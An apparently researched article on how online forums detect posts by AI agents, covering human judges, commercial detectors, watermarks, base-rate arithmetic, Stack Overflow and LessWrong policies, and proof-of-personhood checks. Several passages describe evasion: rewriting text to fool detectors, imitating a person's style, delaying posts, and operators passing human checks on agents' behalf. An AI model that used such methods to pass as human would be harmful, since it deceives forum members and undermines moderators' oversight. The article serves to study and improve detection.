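The zero in the last row is optimistic, because the five readers saw only 150 human articles. A panel that wrongly flags 2% of human articles would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes on 150 of them. At that 2% rate, it would wrongly flag 190 posts on this forum, and precision would fall to 72%.

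People who are bad at spotting agents don't know it. The infrequent users rated their confidence at 4.0 out of five on average and the frequent users at 4.4, so a moderator who receives two confident reports can't tell which comes from the better judge. The infrequent users took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine, while the frequent users knew which words models overuse and that people make more grammatical mistakes.

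Forum moderators would probably do worse than the five frequent users. Professional journalists wrote the human articles, and every reader was a native English speaker. Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, which may give a moderator only two sentences to judge. The readers also had four to eight minutes for each article, judging by their pay of $2 an article, or $15 to $30 an hour.

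Skill can also go out of date. One of the five caught 93% of the articles by earlier models, but only five of 30 by o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. The other four still recognised most of them, so the failure didn't show in the majority vote. A small forum may have just one moderator with this skill, and nobody would notice if that moderator started missing posts by a new model. All the models in the study date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for agents running on 2026 models.

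Later work also finds large differences between readers. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged 500 texts in ten genres and were right about 59% of the time. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), a search for the upper limit of human accuracy, reports average accuracy of 87.6% for 19 annotators across nine languages. Professional experience with students' writing doesn't seem to be enough for high accuracy. In one study covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine texts and 64% of human ones.

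Training might help moderators, but the evidence is mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research on GPT-3, an early model, in which training raised readers' accuracy only to about 55%. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people learned when they got explicit feedback on their answers, and became better at judging their own ability. Moderators seldom get that kind of feedback. Protests don't reliably show whether a ban was correct, because spammers may protest as well as people who were wrongly banned.

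### Feedback on r/RealOrAI

Members of the subreddit r/RealOrAI post photos, videos and other media and discuss whether each one is real. Some submitters already know the answer and send it privately to the subreddit's bot, which publishes it after 12 hours along with a score for what the commenters believed. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) compared the answers with the scores for 285 posts from May 2025 to April 2026.

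The crowd was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 58% for answering "real" every time. It recognised 95 of the 119 AI-generated items but also called 55 of the 166 real ones AI (a false-positive rate of 33%). The odds that it would misjudge a real item rose by about 16% a month. Its record on AI-generated items seems to have improved at a similar pace, so overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Despite the feedback, members had become more likely to call any item AI, but no better at telling real from fake.

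The 33% probably overstates how often people misjudge ordinary pictures, because submitters choose items to test the crowd, and a real photo that looks fake makes a good test. Skill at spotting odd lighting or extra fingers also doesn't carry over to prose. More usefully for forums, about 70% of the comments that gave reasons relied on how an item looked or sounded, and only 4% on tracing where it came from. Tracing appeared about four times as often in the bot's summaries of each discussion, so the group gave more weight to the better evidence. The nearest equivalent for a forum post is checking the account's history. A member who links to the comment about the gas boiler helps a moderator far more than one who says the heat-pump answer sounds like ChatGPT.

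### Stack Overflow's suspended members

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers soon after the chatbot came out in November 2022, and its moderators could suspend people for 30 days on a first offence. On 29 May 2023, Stack Exchange (2023), the company behind the site, privately told moderators across its network to stop suspending anyone for AI-generated content. Its staff had found that detectors often misclassified posts written before ChatGPT existed. They also stopped accepting moderators' intuition or how fast someone answered as proof. Moderators could act only if the author freely admitted using a model or had left in obvious chatbot text, such as a sentence about its knowledge cutoff.

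The next day, the company published a shorter version that didn't match the private one. Moderators used Discord to organise a strike and launched a public petition on 5 June. In IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, says the protesters are 22% of moderators. Mithical, a moderator, replies that these 127 people make up most of the network's most active teams.

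Stack Exchange then published its case that many of the suspended people were innocent. Among members who posted at least three answers in a week, the share suspended within three weeks rose from about 0.4% to 6.6% after moderators were allowed to suspend people for using ChatGPT. If all those suspended members were using ChatGPT, they must have been posting at least 330 generated answers a week, but the company estimated that the whole site received only 70 to 100. It based the estimate on the drafts that the site saves whenever a writer pauses, since someone who pastes in a finished answer leaves fewer drafts than someone who types it.

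On those figures, at least two-thirds of the suspended people had done nothing wrong. But the estimate of generated answers is weak. If ChatGPT users had begun editing its answers on the site before posting, they would have left more drafts, and the estimate would have fallen even if the number of generated answers had not. The company also defended its method by noting that early results matched the number of actions moderators were taking, although it now considered moderators' judgements unreliable.

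Mad Scientist, in *Dear SE, please stop disparaging the moderators in the press*, objected that moderators had decided each suspension by their own analysis, with a detector's result as at most one part of it. Mad Scientist was right that the company had told moderators it couldn't be sure the suspensions were correct, and then told reporters they were unnecessary. In its June post, the company conceded that it couldn't list any proven mistakes, because it assumed that nobody could reliably tell AI answers from human ones.

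Moderators couldn't prove that they had been right, either. When people appealed, the company's staff often couldn't verify the suspension, which they said almost never happened with other offences. Suspending one in 15 of a site's busiest contributors on evidence that nobody can check is hard to defend, even if most of the decisions were correct. One member asked why the company hadn't shown moderators the draft counts. These couldn't have settled a case, since many people write elsewhere and paste, but they would have given moderators and appeal staff some evidence besides the prose.

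By late July the company had replaced the May instruction, and the two sides were moving towards agreement on how people could identify generated posts. The AI policy set off the strike, but the strike also had older causes. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2,070 messages and 14 interviews, traced the anger to years in which the company had made decisions without the community. If the company had kept its volunteers' trust, it might have been able to question their accuracy without losing their work.

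### Wikipedia's two rules

Wikipedia's volunteers started with the kind of chatbot traces that Stack Exchange had still accepted as proof. In August 2025 the English edition allowed speedy deletion of suspected machine-written articles, which skips the usual week of discussion. Editors typically use it when an article contains a phrase meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or cites sources that don't exist. Editors who rely on these signs seldom mistake a person's writing for a chatbot's, because a human author has little reason to write such a phrase or invent a source. Other editors can also check the signs.

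The rule mostly catches people who didn't read what they pasted. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a volunteer group that cleans up AI text on Wikipedia, called it a "band-aid", since other suspect articles could stay up for a week while editors discussed them. In March 2026 the community banned the use of models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or translate from another language's Wikipedia. The ban also covers articles without leftovers, where editors have to rely on their own judgement or the author's honesty.

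A ban can work on honest people even if nobody can enforce it reliably. Seven of the 15 moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed said that AI posts had become less common after their communities made rules. Wikipedia has made its own rule harder to overlook: since September 2026, its editing page has warned people who paste text that contains a chatbot's hidden markings. But "bots obviously don't read rules," as a moderator of r/explainlikeimfive put it, and neither measure does much to stop an agent whose operator doesn't care about them.

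### BotDefense's four reversals a month

BotDefense was a volunteer project that banned bots from any subreddit that asked for its help. Members and moderators submitted suspicious accounts, and volunteers reviewed them with the help of software. It began in 2019 with a list of 879 accounts. When BotDefense announced its closure in 2023, it covered 3,650 subreddits and listed 144,926 accounts. It typically reversed about four bans a month after appeals.

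In January 2023 the volunteers added 10,070 accounts, so four reversals would suggest one mistake in about 2,500 bans. The real number of mistakes was almost certainly higher, because a person had to notice the ban, work out who was behind it, write an appeal and convince reviewers who had learned to expect criminals and karma farmers. Lurkers and people who had posted only once in a subreddit might not bother. If only one wrongly banned person in 50 appealed successfully, four reversals would mean 200 mistakes, or 2% of January's bans. There is no way to know whether one in 50 is close. Regular members had a strong reason to appeal, because a BotDefense ban applied in thousands of subreddits, and some successful appeals may have come from skilled liars.

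Even a low error rate would be weak evidence that volunteers can spot AI agents. Many bots of that period copied other people's posts to collect karma, which a reviewer can prove by finding the original. That method doesn't work on an agent that writes a new comment each time.

The project closed because it lost access to evidence. Its volunteers relied on Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit posts, and after Reddit blocked the archive, they banned only 5,517 malicious bots in May 2023. Reddit then changed its terms for outside software that used its data, and the volunteers concluded that they could no longer do the job. Moderators who judge accounts by their history depend on the site's owner for access to that history.

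### Accusations, mass reports and tired moderators

A false accusation can hurt someone before any moderator sees it. When a member answers a stranger's comment with "this is AI", the stranger usually has no way to prove otherwise. A moderator of r/politics told Lloyd and colleagues that such accusations are a form of incivility. On the earlier figures, about 19 in 20 accusations would be wrong if the accusers rarely wrote with models themselves, and people writing in a second language may be wrongly accused more often than others. Flagging the comment privately would give moderators the same information without insulting the person who wrote it. Moderators can also make false accusations. One from r/explainlikeimfive said that the team sometimes watches an account for a while before deciding, which protects people but also lets an agent keep posting.

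Some people misuse flags on purpose. Reddit doesn't tell moderators who sent a report, so if ten friends report a member they dislike, their reports can look like ten independent concerns. Some subreddits have AutoModerator hide a post once it has enough reports. Accusations of AI use suit this tactic because the friends don't need evidence and their target can't disprove the charge. Anyone with spare accounts can do the same alone. At 26 cents for each American verification, ten reports would cost $2.60 on a subreddit that counts reports from new accounts. A moderator who approves a post can choose to ignore further reports about it, but the group can report the member's next post.

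Nobody seems to know how common coordinated reporting is. A few moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey asked for better ways to detect it, such as information about who sends the reports, but the researchers didn't count incidents.

Accurate flags take up moderators' time too. A moderator of r/AskHistorians complained about having to read each suspect answer all the way through. At five minutes each, 100 suspect comments a day would take more than eight hours. Of the 110 moderators in the survey, 43 spent one to five hours a week on all their moderating, and only 14 spent more than 20.

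SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, has nevertheless decided to rely on people. Its director, Philip Cohen, wrote in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* (2026) that its moderators insist on "human judgments" and won't defer to automated systems or join an arms race against the people who run the machines. They strive for fairness, he wrote, but don't promise an "algorithmically pure policy". Cohen gives no figures for how often the moderators are right. On the texts that Kalashnikova and colleagues used, two detection tools scored 88% and people scored 59%. But SocArXiv's moderators also have to decide whether a paper meets scholarly standards, which detection tools don't measure.

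SocArXiv also had to reduce how much its moderators read. From November 2025 it turned away most papers about AI for about three months, both to relieve the moderators and to give itself time to write the policy. Authors could post those papers on other servers. A heat-pump forum can't suspend questions about heat pumps in the same way, because answering them is its main purpose.

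## How accurate are automated detectors?

SocArXiv's moderators don't need detectors because they have to assess each paper anyway. Moderators of a forum that receives 10,000 comments a day can't read everything, but software can score every comment. Text detectors score the wording, and account detectors score behaviour, such as when an account posts and how it signed up.

### How text detectors work

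A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and usually picking one of the likelier ones. A detector can make the same estimates for the words in a finished comment. After "my heat pump keeps icing", a model might give "up" a probability of 90% and "over" 2%. If nearly every word in a comment was a likely choice, a model may well have written it. Misspellings, odd comparisons and sudden changes of subject make a text harder to predict, which suggests a person wrote it.

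The usual measure of this is perplexity. If a model gives the N words of a comment the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave each word in a comment a one in ten chance, the comment's perplexity is 10. GPTZero, a commercial detector, combines perplexity with a measure of how much it varies across the text, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The weakness of this approach is that people write predictable sentences too. For example, many people give the advice to turn off the power before opening the unit in nearly the same words.

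Other detectors learn the difference from examples. Developers collect texts whose origin they know and adjust a neural network until its scores separate the human texts from the machine ones. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. To reduce false positives, Pangram's developers also search for human texts that the network mislabels as machine-written and train it on those.

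A trained detector may learn the quirks of its training examples rather than general features of machine writing. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes a system that scored 97.34 out of 100 on a standard benchmark, using a measure that combines precision with the share of machine texts caught. The researchers examined which features drove the predictions and found that many detectors depend on stylistic cues specific to one dataset. The models that did best on familiar data were also the most closely fitted to it.

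A watermark lets a detector identify AI text without judging its style. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half for each word the model writes, and the model slightly favours the "green" half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green words. A person who doesn't know the key will use about half green words whatever their style, so a watermark shouldn't penalise people for writing plainly. But it works only if the model's maker adds it and lets forums check for it. An operator can choose a model without one, and rewriting a text removes some of the green words.

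Watermarks also show why short comments are hard to judge. Suppose a model picks green words 70% of the time. In a 25-word comment, it will use 17 or 18 on average, while a person will use 12 or 13. If a forum flags comments with at least 18 green words, it catches about 51% of the watermarked comments and wrongly flags about 2% of the human ones. In a 400-word post, the averages are 280 and 200. Flagging posts with at least 240 green words catches nearly every watermarked one and wrongly flags fewer than one human post in 20,000. Other text detectors also add up many small clues, and short comments contain few of them.

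### Tests on longer passages

A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more people. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest starting from the false-positive rate an organisation is willing to accept, which they call a policy cap, and setting each detector's threshold to meet it.

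Researchers tested Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from Amazon reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of nearly 1,000, and on matching passages written by four models. With false positives capped at 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of any model's passages, and Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, depending on the model. GPTZero caught none, because its scores were too coarse to allow a false positive rate between zero and 0.7%. With a 1% cap, it missed at most 3%.

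These results slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested. A forum can't do that unless it already knows which comments came from machines. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine ones. Finding no false flags in 1,992 human passages is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.15%, or 15 false flags per 10,000 human comments.

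The test also included a free detector that OpenAI had trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. At the same threshold, it labelled 95% of the human passages as machine-written. A volunteer forum that picks a detector because it is free could wrongly flag many of its human members' posts.

GPT-4.1 and the other three models in that test are now old. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on text from three models that were recent at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. When the models had only a basic prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog, every detector caught at least 99% of their passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or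 4%. Long passages from newer models are therefore still detectable, at least when nobody tries to disguise them.

### Tests on forum-length comments

Most forum comments are much shorter than 500 words. Jabarian and Imas looked separately at passages of fewer than 50 words, about 160 from people and the same number from each model. Pangram wrongly flagged roughly 1.2% of these human passages and GPTZero 2.4%. Originality.ai rejected some of the short passages because they had too few words to score. GPTZero missed a fifth of the short restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Pangram missed 7%. Some other figures come from very few texts. GPTZero's worst miss rate, 44% for news by Claude Opus 4, seems to be based on four missed passages out of nine.

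Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a far lower false-positive rate, about 1 in 10,000 both overall and for questions and answers on social media. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Pangram flagged none of the short human passages at the 0.5 threshold, so the 1.2% probably reflects the much lower thresholds that Jabarian and Imas used to catch more machine text. But 160 passages are too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000, and Pangram's own figure for recipes is 0.23%, more than 20 times its overall rate. Step-by-step repair advice may resemble recipes more than conversation.

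In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from real Reddit and Telegram discussions in 17 languages. A model read up to ten of a person's past conversations and wrote a description of that person. Another model then used the description to write a reply at the point in a thread where the person had replied. The generated replies averaged 136 characters, or roughly 25 words.

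The researchers report each detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a random machine message a higher score than a random human one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1. Existing detectors had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.70. The researchers also trained their own detectors on this kind of imitation, and the best reached 0.97. Its AUC rose from 0.92 for messages under 50 characters to 0.99 for those over 150.

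The researchers then tested the same detector on posts from real Twitter bots whose messages had revealed what they were. Its score fell to 0.71, so a forum that bought it because of its high score on the researchers' own data would have been misled. The test also covered only bots from 2023 that had exposed themselves, and the researchers warn that more advanced ones may be much harder to detect.

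*CrisisFake* (2026) shows how badly a detector can do on unfamiliar material. It tested OSM-Det, a detector designed for social media, on posts about disasters. OSM-Det had reached an AUC of 0.999 on the kind of data its developers used, but it flagged 39.0% of the machine posts in this test and 37.8% of the human ones. Binoculars, a free method that uses a pair of language models to measure predictability, flagged few human posts but missed almost all the machine ones. *CrisisFake* also tested general language models as judges. Llama did worse than chance, flagging 13.3% of the machine posts and 19.2% of the human ones. These models were fairly small, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot to judge a suspicious comment.

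| Text | Detector | Machine text caught | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-word passages, basic prompt (Epoch AI) | Pangram | 100% | 0% |
| 500-word passages, basic prompt (Epoch AI) | Originality.ai | over 99% | 4% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words (Jabarian and Imas) | Pangram | 99–100% | 1.9% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words (Jabarian and Imas) | GPTZero | 87–99% | 3.0% |
| Disaster posts (*CrisisFake*) | Binoculars | 1.8% | 1.4% |
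| Disaster posts (*CrisisFake*) | OSM-Det | 39% | 38% |

The choice of detector matters as much as the length of the text. A good detector can be affordable, though it is still expensive for a hobby forum with no income. At the prices Jabarian and Imas list for passages under 50 words, checking 10,000 comments a day would cost about $16 a day with Pangram, or $5,900 a year, and about $40 a day with GPTZero.

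Trokhymovych and colleagues got much better results by judging accounts instead of single messages. When they averaged the scores of all of an account's messages, their best detector's AUC on the real Twitter bots rose to 0.99. With just 20 messages per account, it was about 0.97, but an agent limited to two comments a day would take ten days to write that many. The method also can't distinguish an agent from a person who has a model tidy all their comments, because a model has written or edited everything in both accounts.

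### Rewriting and newer models

Operators can try to avoid detection by having a model's text rewritten. Jabarian and Imas ran every machine-written passage through a commercial rewriting tool and scored it again. Pangram missed no more than 5% in any category, while Originality.ai missed up to 21% and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. Rewriting could also introduce errors. One rewritten passage credited its advice to a "Council of Mayo Clinic", which wasn't in the original. A reader who checks facts might catch a comment that a detector has missed.

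Models can also imitate a particular person's writing. When Epoch AI gave each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, Pangram missed 10% of the results, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to catch, with miss rates of 24% to 29%. For blog posts, Pangram missed 4%. Epoch counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, and counting it as a catch would have lowered Pangram's overall miss rate to 6%.

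More capable models make detection harder, though good training limits the loss of accuracy. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested detectors on messages from a model with about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and from one with 235 billion. The AUC of the Binoculars detector fell from 0.73 to 0.61 on the larger model, while that of the researchers' best detector fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. They conclude that developers have to keep retraining detectors on the latest models. A forum therefore can't assume that last year's test results still apply. The researchers also say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically and that a person should review any punishment.

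### What account detectors measure

An account detector looks at how a comment was entered and ignores what it says. If 200 words appear in the reply box ten seconds after the page loads, nobody typed them there, because an ordinary typist needs about five minutes. But people who dictate or paste from another program also produce text without normal keystrokes, so the detector can mistake them for agents, and an agent can pass the timing check by waiting before it posts.

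Posting times over days or weeks are more informative than a single fast reply, because few people answer questions at every hour of the day for a week. Trokhymovych and colleagues list high posting rates, regular activity and unusual patterns of connections as the traditional signs of a social bot, but add that detection based on these signs works poorly against sophisticated bots that use language models. The Zurich accounts, for example, posted at an ordinary human pace.

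Sites can also look for warning signs at registration. Facebook (2019) said it checked for suspicious email addresses and for features shared by earlier fake accounts, and that it blocked most of the fake accounts it caught within minutes of their creation. Twitter looked for unconfirmed email addresses and for one person opening several accounts at once. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied tweets about the 2020 American elections and found that abnormal spikes in new accounts can give early warning of an organised campaign. A spike can also have an innocent cause, such as a popular video that sends thousands of viewers to a forum.

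Facebook also blocked entire ranges of internet addresses from reaching the site, and acknowledged that it couldn't know how many sign-up attempts this stopped. It couldn't have known how many came from real people, either. Someone who shares an address range with a spam operation may never get far enough to complain, so false positives at sign-up are the hardest to count.

Comparing accounts can reveal patterns that no single account shows. If fifteen accounts with no prior contact praise one brand of heat pump in the same week, each may look normal by itself. Stack Overflow (2026) compares each new post with spam that the network has recently removed, and treats a close match as likely spam. It had previously relied on lists of forbidden words and patterns, but struggled to block spammers' phone numbers without also blocking programmers who asked how to check that a phone number is valid.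 The new filter doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote a post, but it offers little protection against the first post of a new campaign.

A site's owner has better evidence for detecting bot accounts than its moderators do. Reddit lets members hide their posting history, and PPC Land reported that moderators had noticed bot farms using this setting to avoid review. Reddit's systems can still read the hidden posts. Account detectors are difficult to test independently because the site controls the data. Recent error rates for them are much scarcer than for text detectors.

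### What a 1% error rate does to a forum

Suppose a detector catches 90% of agents' comments and wrongly flags 1% of people's. On a forum with 10,000 comments a day, 3% of them written by agents, it will catch 270 of the agents' 300 comments and flag 97 of the 9,700 human ones. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that agents wrote, is 270 out of 367, or 74%. If agents write only 0.3% of the comments, the detector will catch 27 of 30 and still flag about 100 human ones, which lowers its precision to 21%.

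In general, with a base rate b:

precision = (detection rate × b) ÷ (detection rate × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

For this detector, half the flags are correct when agents write about 1.1% of comments. Below that, most flags fall on people. A higher detection rate barely helps. Even if the detector caught every agent at the 0.3% base rate, precision would rise only from 21% to 23%. Reducing the false-positive rate makes a much larger difference:

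| False-positive rate | Human comments flagged per day | Precision if agents write 3% | Precision if agents write 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97–100 | 74% | 21% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 97% | 73% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 99.6% | 96% |

Even a forum with few agents can have reasonable confidence in Pangram's flags if the company's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 holds for short comments, but not if the rate is the roughly 1% that Jabarian and Imas found on their shortest passages. Forums need much larger independent tests on comments like their own to know which row of the table applies to them.

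The base rate, or the share of posts that AI wrote, also matters, and researchers usually estimate it with a detector. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI generated around 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts made between January 2022 and July 2024. The estimate comes from Sun and colleagues, who also developed the detector OSM-Det. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, those errors would account for about two-fifths of the 2.5%, unless the researchers corrected for them.

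The correction is simple if the error rates are known:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the 0.3% example, the detector flags 127 of 10,000 comments. Taken at face value, this would mean machines wrote 1.27% of the comments, about four times the true share. The formula gives the correct 0.3%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses a more elaborate correction for web pages, and tests its detectors on pages from before 2022 to see how often they wrongly flag human writing. A forum can do the same with its old comments. Any flag on a comment from 2019 is almost certainly a mistake, so 10,000 such comments would give a fairly good estimate of the false-positive rate. The main weakness of this check is that people who joined later may write differently.

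### One member, fifty comments

At a 1% false-positive rate, a member's risk of being wrongly flagged grows with each comment. If a member writes 50 comments and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A forum that suspends people after a single flag would eventually suspend many of its most active members.

Requiring several flags before acting works if the detector's errors are independent. With a 1% false-positive rate and 1,000 members who each post 50 comments, about 395 members would get at least one false flag, but only about 14 would get three or more. However, a detector reacts to features of a person's writing, and these usually persist from one comment to the next. At the same 1% rate, all 500 false flags could fall on 20 members, with half of each member's comments flagged. The other 980 members would get no false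 flags, so they wouldn't notice the problem.

Each of the 20 would have about 25 flags, and moderators would probably read that as overwhelming evidence. Averaging an account's scores has the same flaw, because it cancels out random errors but can't correct for a writing style that scores high every time.

Epoch AI's results suggest that detector errors cluster in certain kinds of writing. Fiction made up a third of the human passages but accounted for 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false flags. On a forum, false flags might fall mostly on people who write very formally or in a second language.

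### LessWrong's automatic rejections

LessWrong automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on a text detector. Its earlier policy told authors not to write in the typical style of an AI assistant, and moderators enforced this fairly consistently on newcomers but very inconsistently on established members. In March 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* extended automatic rejection to "approved" users, whose posts normally appear without review. The moderators announced that they would lower the threshold after several months of watching the results.

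LessWrong suits detectors better than most forums do. Its posts are often long, and one moderator mentioned Pangram, which wrongly flagged none of the 165 human blog passages in Epoch's test. Extending the rule to established members is also fairer than enforcing it only on newcomers. But a wrongly rejected post may have taken days to write, and lowering a threshold can't reduce false positives and may add more. Authors who think their text needs no label can ask moderators to check it before they publish. The EA Forum takes less risk by using its detector's scores to label posts instead of rejecting them.

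It's hard to define a detector's mistakes under LessWrong's rule, because the rule depends on how heavily a model edited the text, while a detector measures only how much the result resembles machine text. The moderator who mentioned Pangram suggested that a high score there is one way to decide whether a text needs a label. If moderators use the score to define what the rule covers, they have no separate standard for judging whether the detector is wrong.

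Neel Nanda's dictated posts scored zero on LessWrong's detector. He had given the model samples of his past writing, much as Epoch did in its imitation test, so the score may mean that the text was his own or that the model imitated him well. Newcomers who ask a model for help may have no past writing to give it, so the same threshold could in practice be stricter for them than for established authors, who have years of samples.

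The announcement gives neither the threshold nor a false-positive rate. LessWrong could publish a false-positive rate without much effort by running the detector on its posts from before 2022.

### Reddit's removal figures

Reddit's automated systems check for suspicious signs as soon as someone creates an account. If an account gets past this check, language models read its posts for what Reddit calls "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior". On 6 July 2026, Reddit said its automated systems block 23 million views of spam a day, catch roughly 25,000 spam posts and comments, and revoke close to 2 million fake votes (Engadget, *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*).

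The figure for blocked views is the least certain of the three, because Reddit has to estimate how many people would have seen each post. Three weeks earlier, Huffman had given it as "up to" 23 million. None of the three figures measures AI agents specifically, and neither does Reddit's count of removed bot accounts.

Reddit also said that members' exposure to spam fell by 20% in the first quarter of 2026, but press accounts disagree about which earlier period it used for comparison. Bloomberg and Social Media Today report a drop from a year earlier, while Engadget reports a drop from the previous quarter. The difference is large, because a 20% fall every quarter would amount to a 59% fall over a year.

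Reddit attributes the growth in detected spam mainly to better tools, not to a meaningful increase in spam. That may be right, but the count would also rise if the tools wrongly flagged more innocent people. The count also doesn't show how much spam the tools miss. Shanzila Ahmed, whose agency plants content on Reddit to get brands into chatbots' answers, told Bloomberg that Reddit had removed some of the agency's posts. ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day of their creation, and Ahmed responds to the removals by continuing to publish new ones.

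Social Media Today reports that Reddit reduced false positives by more than 40%, but none of the press accounts give the false-positive rate before or after the change. For example, a 40% cut would lower a 5% rate to 3%, or 300 false flags per 10,000 human posts, but would lower a 0.1% rate to 0.06%, or six false flags per 10,000.

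## What does proof of personhood prove?

When a detector flags an account, a forum can ask for proof that a person is behind it instead of restricting it straight away. This evidence doesn't depend on writing style, so someone whose prose happens to resemble a model's can still clear themselves. But people use the term "proof of personhood" for checks that support four different claims:

- A person was present during the check.
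- The person is unique, meaning that they haven't already passed the same check for another account.
- The person is a known individual, whose name somebody has confirmed.
- The person wrote the post.

A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum thread about heat pumps could pass checks of presence, uniqueness and identity without having written the answer. Someone who runs an AI agent's account could touch a fingerprint sensor whenever the site asks, then let the agent carry on posting. If that person ran twenty such accounts, a presence check would be a minor inconvenience, but a uniqueness check would block nineteen of them.

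Companies sometimes conflate these claims. In October 2026 the video-call service Zoom adopted badges from World, an iris-scanning company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes the badge as a sign that callers are human and that they are who they claim to be. An iris scan can show whether the same eye has enrolled before, but it doesn't supply a name, so confirming who a caller is requires other evidence.

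### Reddit's three kinds of check

Under its March 2026 policy, Reddit checks only accounts that look automated. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes the company as saying this "will be rare and will not apply to most users." Reddit may restrict accounts that don't pass. Huffman described three ways to check and prefers the ones that reveal the least about the person.

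The lightest check is a passkey, a login key stored by a phone, computer or password manager. The site sends the device a random number, and the device signs that number after the owner unlocks the device with a face, fingerprint or PIN. The site never receives the face or fingerprint. Huffman says in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* that checks like Face ID "actually require a human presence." Reddit is more cautious in its announcement, which says a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something." A password manager is software, so the site has to trust that it waited for a person. One person can also create any number of passkeys, so passkeys can't show that each account belongs to a different person.

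Huffman's example of a stronger check is World ID. A person visits an Orb, a device that photographs their irises, and World checks whether the irises are already enrolled. World also offers weaker checks under the same name. Biometric Update lists a selfie as low assurance, an official identity document as medium, and the Orb-based "Human" level as high. A forum that accepts World ID without specifying the level may therefore get no more than a selfie. In March, Reddit was still only considering World ID, and its first checks used passkeys and Face ID.

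Reddit's least preferred option is government ID, which it uses where the law requires. Some of its age checks go through a company called Persona. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, Reddit keeps only the result and the person's birthdate, and Persona doesn't see which subreddits they visit. So Persona knows who the member is, but Reddit doesn't. Even this check can fail. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a matching driver's licence.

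| Claim | Passkey | World ID after an Orb scan | Government ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person was present | Probably, during the check | Yes at the Orb; later checks rely on the phone | Only if the check includes a reliable live test |
| The person is unique | No | Yes, among people World has enrolled | Only if the checker refuses to accept a document twice |
| The person is a known individual | No | No | Yes, to whoever checks the document |
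| The person wrote the post | No | No | No |

For all three, Reddit promises to use only systems that hide a member's real identity from Reddit and their username from the outside company. Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human* reproduces Reddit's statement.

#### What the check does to false positives

A check makes a detector's mistakes less harmful. Suppose a detector flags 27 accounts that agents run and 100 that people run, a precision of 21%, as in the earlier example where agents were rare. Before restricting any of them, Reddit asks for a passkey. Of the 100 people, 95 pass, and five refuse or have no suitable device. Operators pass the check for ten of the agents. Reddit then restricts 17 agents and five people, and precision rises to 77%.

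The drawback is that ten agents have now passed a human check at very little cost to their operators. At $15 an hour, ten seconds of someone's time costs about four cents. Operators already do something similar with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to stop bots. Adler and colleagues note that bots can send these puzzles to people who solve them for a fraction of a cent each.

#### Members' objections

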